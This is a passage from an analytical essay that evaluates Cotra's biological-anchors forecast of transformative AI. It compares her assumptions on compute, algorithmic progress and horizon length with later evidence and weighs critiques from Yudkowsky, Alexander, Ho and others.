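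Other people's inputs can move the date just as far the other way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, whose entrants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered questions close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model for Hadshar to run it with their median answers. They expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million by 2024, and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. They also expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, though they expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. With these inputs, the model's median date was about 2090, and slower growth in spending was the biggest single reason for the delay.

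The superforecasters' inputs imply about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, they gave 3.75%. Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the 2020 requirement, which the tournament hadn't covered. Another forecaster instead replaced that distribution with one he found reasonable, kept Cotra's other inputs, and got a median of around 2030.

So the same framework gives medians from about 2030 to 2090, depending on whose inputs it uses. Cotra's own curve is wide, with an 8% chance of TAI before 2030 and 78% by 2100, but nearly all of that spread comes from the compute requirement. Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, objects that the model is overconfident because it treats rates such as the price halving time as fixed values, when they should be distributions that change over time. The worked example supports his objection, because a different rate of algorithmic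 progress moved the date by twelve years with the same anchor, and Cotra's curve includes no uncertainty of that kind. Alexander adds that if the rates had been distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified algorithmic progress as crucial.

### Is horizon length the largest uncertainty?

Ho, citing Cotra, writes that the horizon length matters most. Cotra does say this, but in a passage about the neural network anchors. She told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important number to get right, and that the horizon length came second.

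Brain speed affects every anchor, at least indirectly, and affects the neural network ones most. Their compute requirement grows with the 1.8th power of brain speed, so a tenfold error in brain speed changes it about sixtyfold, while a tenfold error in the horizon changes it only tenfold. But the horizon is less certain. Carlsmith's range for brain speed covers four orders of magnitude, which becomes about seven in training compute, while the possible horizons, from one second to a billion seconds, cover nine.

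Alexander argued in 2026, again on Astral Codex Ten, that none of this matters very much, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and keeping only the medium horizon barely changes the model's estimates. That is plausible for the median, since the medium horizon is near the middle of the distribution. But the true horizon still matters. If we learned that it was short or long, the forecast would move a good deal, since the simplified date is 2035 for the short horizon and 2063 for the long one. One reader who put all the weight on the short horizon, in a slightly modified copy of the model, got a median of 2041, about ten years earlier than before.

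Alexander also argues that because the forecast has to cover about twelve orders of magnitude, the differences between horizons matter little compared with something that compounds every year, like algorithmic progress. The strength of this argument depends on the growth rate. Each step from one horizon range to the next adds three orders of magnitude, which takes about eight years at 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. It takes four years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and less than three at the total growth rate Alexander reports for recent years. But once Cotra's limits apply, it takes more than 20 years. Alexander is broadly right if progress is fast and no limit is near, but in Cotra's own model horizon length matters a great deal.

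Her formula assumes that compute rises in proportion to the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested this assumption with a toy task. A program guesses which handwritten digit it is shown and immediately gets a reward if it is right, so the task requires no looking ahead. The experimenters made it harder by having the training algorithm also credit each reward to earlier guesses, over a horizon that they varied from 1 to 256 steps. This extra credit is noise, and the program needs more examples to average it out.

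Their theory predicted that the number of examples would be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon:

examples needed ≈ a + b × horizon

Here a and b depend on the size of the model and the required performance. Hilton and colleagues counted the examples needed to reduce the error rate to 1%, and the results followed the formula closely, though less closely for short horizons and large models. At long horizons the fixed part becomes negligible, so the number of examples needed is nearly proportional to the horizon, as Cotra assumed. At short horizons, a tenfold longer horizon can require far fewer than ten times as many examples.

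Real tasks can also differ greatly. To make efficient use of compute, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of Dota 2 as on the digits. Hilton and colleagues suggest that longer horizons could explain much of this gap, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

Later work has made scaling in reinforcement learning look more predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, fitted scaling laws in two game environments, and these accurately predicted training runs with up to 100 times as much compute. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) uses Hilton's result to argue that AI agents should get more or fewer turns at a task as their competence changes.

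The digits experiment is limited evidence for Cotra's formula because each digit is independent of the last. The program never has to explore or carry out a long plan, and larger batches can average out all the added noise. Cotra deliberately separated that kind of noise from horizon length. She expected the most compute to be needed for tasks in which a model must act for hours or months before anyone can tell whether it did well, which are very different from classifying handwritten digits with a 256-step horizon.

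## What criticisms have been made, and how have they held up?

Ho left his three questions open, but people had been arguing about them since Cotra posted her draft, and by the end of 2026 there were six years of evidence. The world economy still takes decades to double, so TAI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived and nobody can score her forecast yet. But we can check her inputs against what happened, and one of them was badly off.

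### Is compute really the main driver?

When Ho raised doubts about compute, he also warned that trends break. In his Epoch AI post, he cites evidence that OpenAI's well-known compute trend was already breaking when the company published it. Slower growth in compute would mean later dates than Cotra's. But her biggest error turned out to be about algorithms, which improved much faster than she assumed. Correcting this moves the dates earlier.

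In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch's measurements with the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which accounts for AI's contribution to AI research. Scott Alexander uses Crox's figures on Astral Codex Ten to assess both models. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year. Algorithms improved threefold a year, compared with the roughly 1.3-fold that Cotra and Davidson had assumed. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold, the same number he gives for physical compute alone. This looks like a mistake, because Cotra's inputs from 2025 on multiply out to about 2.5-fold, which is also Crox's figure for Davidson's original model.

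Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch's numbers, but Crox made two changes to reach that date. Faster growth alone moved it from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms. To get the lower figure, he estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a rough guess from a range of 1% to 10%, and used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to get from there to 100%. So about half of the ten-year shift comes from measured growth, and the other half comes from a judgment about how capable those systems were.

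Ho went on to measure algorithmic progress himself. He led a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

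capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. Better algorithms therefore raised capability each year as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

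The result depends heavily on k, which differs between the Llama families. Estimates range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, and over six years that range compounds to ten orders of magnitude. The short and long horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart by Ho's medians and seven by Cotra's, so uncertainty about algorithms can matter as much as uncertainty about the brain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* gives a higher figure, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but it tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and catching up with a known result is probably easier than getting there first.

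In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Cotra's assumptions imply about 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, so she didn't underestimate physical compute, at least for this company.

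Cotra's anchors are measured in the FLOP that training would need with 2020 algorithms. The next table converts a 2026 training run of 10^26 FLOP into those units. The last three columns each show how many times larger an anchor's median is than the converted figure. Cotra's report and Ho's post give different medians for the short horizon, so the table uses both.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total gain, 2020–2026 | Equivalent 2020 FLOP | Short horizon, Ho's median (10^32) | Short horizon, Cotra's median (10^31) | Medium horizon (3 × 10^34) |
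|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 5 | 5 × 10^26 | 210,000 | 21,000 | 62 million |
| Threefold | 730 | 7 × 10^28 | 1,400 | 140 | 410,000 |
| Sixfold | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 | 21 | 2 | 6,400 |

At either of the measured rates, such a run is well past the lifetime anchor's 10^28, yet the economy hasn't transformed. This counts against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra had given a weight of only 5%. The short horizon anchor hasn't been tested in this way because runs haven't reached it yet. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms alone would close the remaining gap in less than two years, even with Ho's higher median. The simplified forecast in the previous section implies about 4 × 10^27 for 2026. The actual figure is 19 times higher at the threefold rate and about 1,200 times higher at the sixfold rate, which puts it three to eight years ahead at Cotra's pace.

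These conversions may be too generous. Cotra capped the total algorithmic gain, and 47,000 is above her cap for every anchor except evolution. Either the caps were too low, or gains on today's benchmarks don't carry over fully to a transformative model. There may also be no single conversion factor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues assumed the rate of progress is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

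"Algorithmic progress" is also an imprecise name for what these studies measure, because it includes gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP per run, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes only 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is far below Ho's sixfold, though such small runs would miss any gains that appear only at scale. Ho noted in 2022 that compute is easier to measure than data. Part of the error may come from the model not accounting for data separately when data was improving quickly.

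Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, doubling research compute while labour stays constant speeds up progress by 37%. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that spending on compute helps improve algorithms, and conclude that growth in the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is proportional to growth in compute.

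If they are right, Ho's warning still matters, because a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Cotra's model can't capture this effect because it treats algorithmic progress as a separate trend that continues at the same rate whatever happens to budgets, and it counts only the compute used in the final training run.

### Is the brain a valid guide?

Ho's footnote to this question cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He mainly argues that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict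 AGI for the year computers first use 20 watts. He thinks counting operations is no better, because the compute a project needs depends on what its researchers understand, and with enough understanding they could need vastly less than evolution did.

One can answer that evolution and engineers both search for designs that work, and have often solved the same problems. If human designs trail nature's by a fairly steady margin across technologies, the brain's performance plus that margin gives a usable estimate. Cotra did roughly this when she compared eyes with cameras and leaves with solar panels.

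But David Schneider-Joseph pointed out, in a comment that Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*, that most of those comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. A kidney outperforms a dialysis machine whatever year it is, so the same comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

The objection is serious because the framework depends on the date. If the estimate isn't tied to 2020, there is no good reason to start counting algorithmic improvements in that year, and starting five years earlier, with threefold improvement each year, changes the requirement by a factor of 243. But part of the calculation is tied to 2020, because Cotra took the amount of training data per parameter from machine learning of the time.

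Yudkowsky compared Cotra's report with older forecasts based on biology, such as Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level computers by about 2010. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky said he didn't think the comparison did much to undermine the report. He also treats the report as one tool for thinking about timelines rather than a complete forecast, which fits his view that the anchors put bounds on the date without pinpointing it.

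This defence against Yudkowsky works fairly well. Someone who thinks researchers will find a way to build TAI with far less compute than evolution used can still accept that evolution's 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough, and TAI arriving early wouldn't contradict an upper bound. But an upper bound near the end of the century doesn't help much with the early dates that mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

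Alexander thinks later evidence has narrowed the anchors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times people on tasks and then finds the longest ones that AI can usually complete. In early 2026, the best systems could usually complete tasks that take a person nearly a day. Alexander concludes that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out and that the one based on years is unlikely, since most projects split into shorter pieces.

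This seems to confuse METR's horizon, which is the length of a task, with Cotra's, which is the wait for feedback during training. A model trained with feedback every few seconds might still be able to finish a day-long task by doing one short step after another, so METR's results don't rule out the short horizon anchor. A training run worth well over 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms that failed to produce TAI would be better evidence against it.

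David Roodman, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, objected to the way she averages anchors that contradict each other. If one witness puts a burglary at two o'clock and another at four, the average is three o'clock, which may be a time neither witness believes. But Cotra averages probabilities, not the amounts of compute. If both witnesses were trusted equally, her method would give two o'clock and four o'clock a 50% chance each, and three o'clock no chance. That is a reasonable way to handle rival hypotheses, as long as each has a real chance of being true.

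Critics of the method now focus most on this condition. One argues that the computation done by nematodes is so obviously irrelevant to building AI that including it should lower one's trust in the rest of the report. Alexander's observation that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out doesn't resolve this objection, because two bad estimates can cancel without making the middle one any better. He acknowledges that the sensible-looking average may have been luck.

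### New paradigms and outside events

Yudkowsky also expected some new development to make the calculation pointless. He argued that nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the day, yet by 1920 building one was routine. He didn't think a change like that would show up as a smooth gain in algorithmic efficiency. He also argued that if existing methods wouldn't produce TAI until the 2050s, people would work hard to find others and would probably succeed sooner. On either argument, TAI would come before Cotra's date.

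In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accepts Yudkowsky's second point but not his first. He says timelines did shorten, but because deep learning paid off early, not because a new paradigm had replaced it. He counts only two changes in the trend of AI progress. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about, and test-time compute (letting a model do more computation before it answers) arrived in 2024. He thinks the second change was too small to be the shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

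A critic of the retrospective replied that test-time compute is exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky meant. By this critic's estimate, GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway because of test-time compute, which a forecast of training compute leaves out. The critic also complained that Alexander was grading on effort, since Cotra's long report was wrong about the date and Yudkowsky's dialogue was closer.

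The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared around that time. Growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues found a 1.95-fold acceleration with their own method, just under the twofold threshold they had set. But that method also finds accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contain none, so its result is weak evidence on its own.

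I lean towards Alexander on the size of the change. A doubling in speed is much less than the difference between no aeroplanes and aeroplanes, and test-time compute is expensive because somebody has to pay for it on every question. But I lean towards his critic on where the change came from, since it did come from outside the model. The critic's scoring is a little generous to Yudkowsky, who took less risk of being wrong by declining to name a year.

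There may already be a third kink. OpenAI has published figures for how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 on, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The best-fitting break is in February 2026, the month Alexander published his count of two. The evidence for the faster decline is less than a year of data from one company, and predicting code better isn't the same as being able to do more. But the change shows that Ho was right to distrust extrapolation over more than several years, even if the surprises so far have come from progress speeding up.

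The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depends mostly on the assumption that Moore's law continues. Alexander says he never entirely understood this, because every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. But an end to falling chip prices is far more likely than a meteor strike, and the forecast depends heavily on those prices. If the price of compute had stopped falling in 2025 and everything else in the simplified medium-horizon example stayed the same, the largest project in 2100 could afford about 9 × 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms under Cotra's limits on spending and algorithms, which is about a thirtieth of what it would need.

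The forecast turned out to be off because of its rate of algorithmic progress, not its chip prices. nostalgebraist had also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra took this rate from a single paper on image classifiers. Alexander credits him with seeing that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

Ho's question also covers outside events that could hold AI back, such as an agreement between AI companies. By late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on prediction error, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea, though he sees drawbacks in using prediction error alone. If companies adopted such limits, the date of TAI would depend partly on progress in monitoring, which Cotra's model doesn't include.

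### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. She attributed most of the change to thinking more and talking to people, rather than to events in the world. Some readers find this suspicious and wonder whether the original date was partly influenced by what sounded respectable in 2020, and whether she would have adjusted other inputs if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. They point out that her update lists several reasons for an earlier date, none of which is simply faster algorithmic progress, so the model could have produced an earlier date all along.

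Alexander investigated this suspicion and found it less convincing than before. Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress in deep learning, and even if she had adjusted its figure upwards instead of downwards, the forecast would still have been much too late. The suspicion is also hard to test, and one could raise it against almost any forecaster who changes their mind in the same direction as everyone else. Alexander guesses that Cotra's forecast is now even earlier than 2040.
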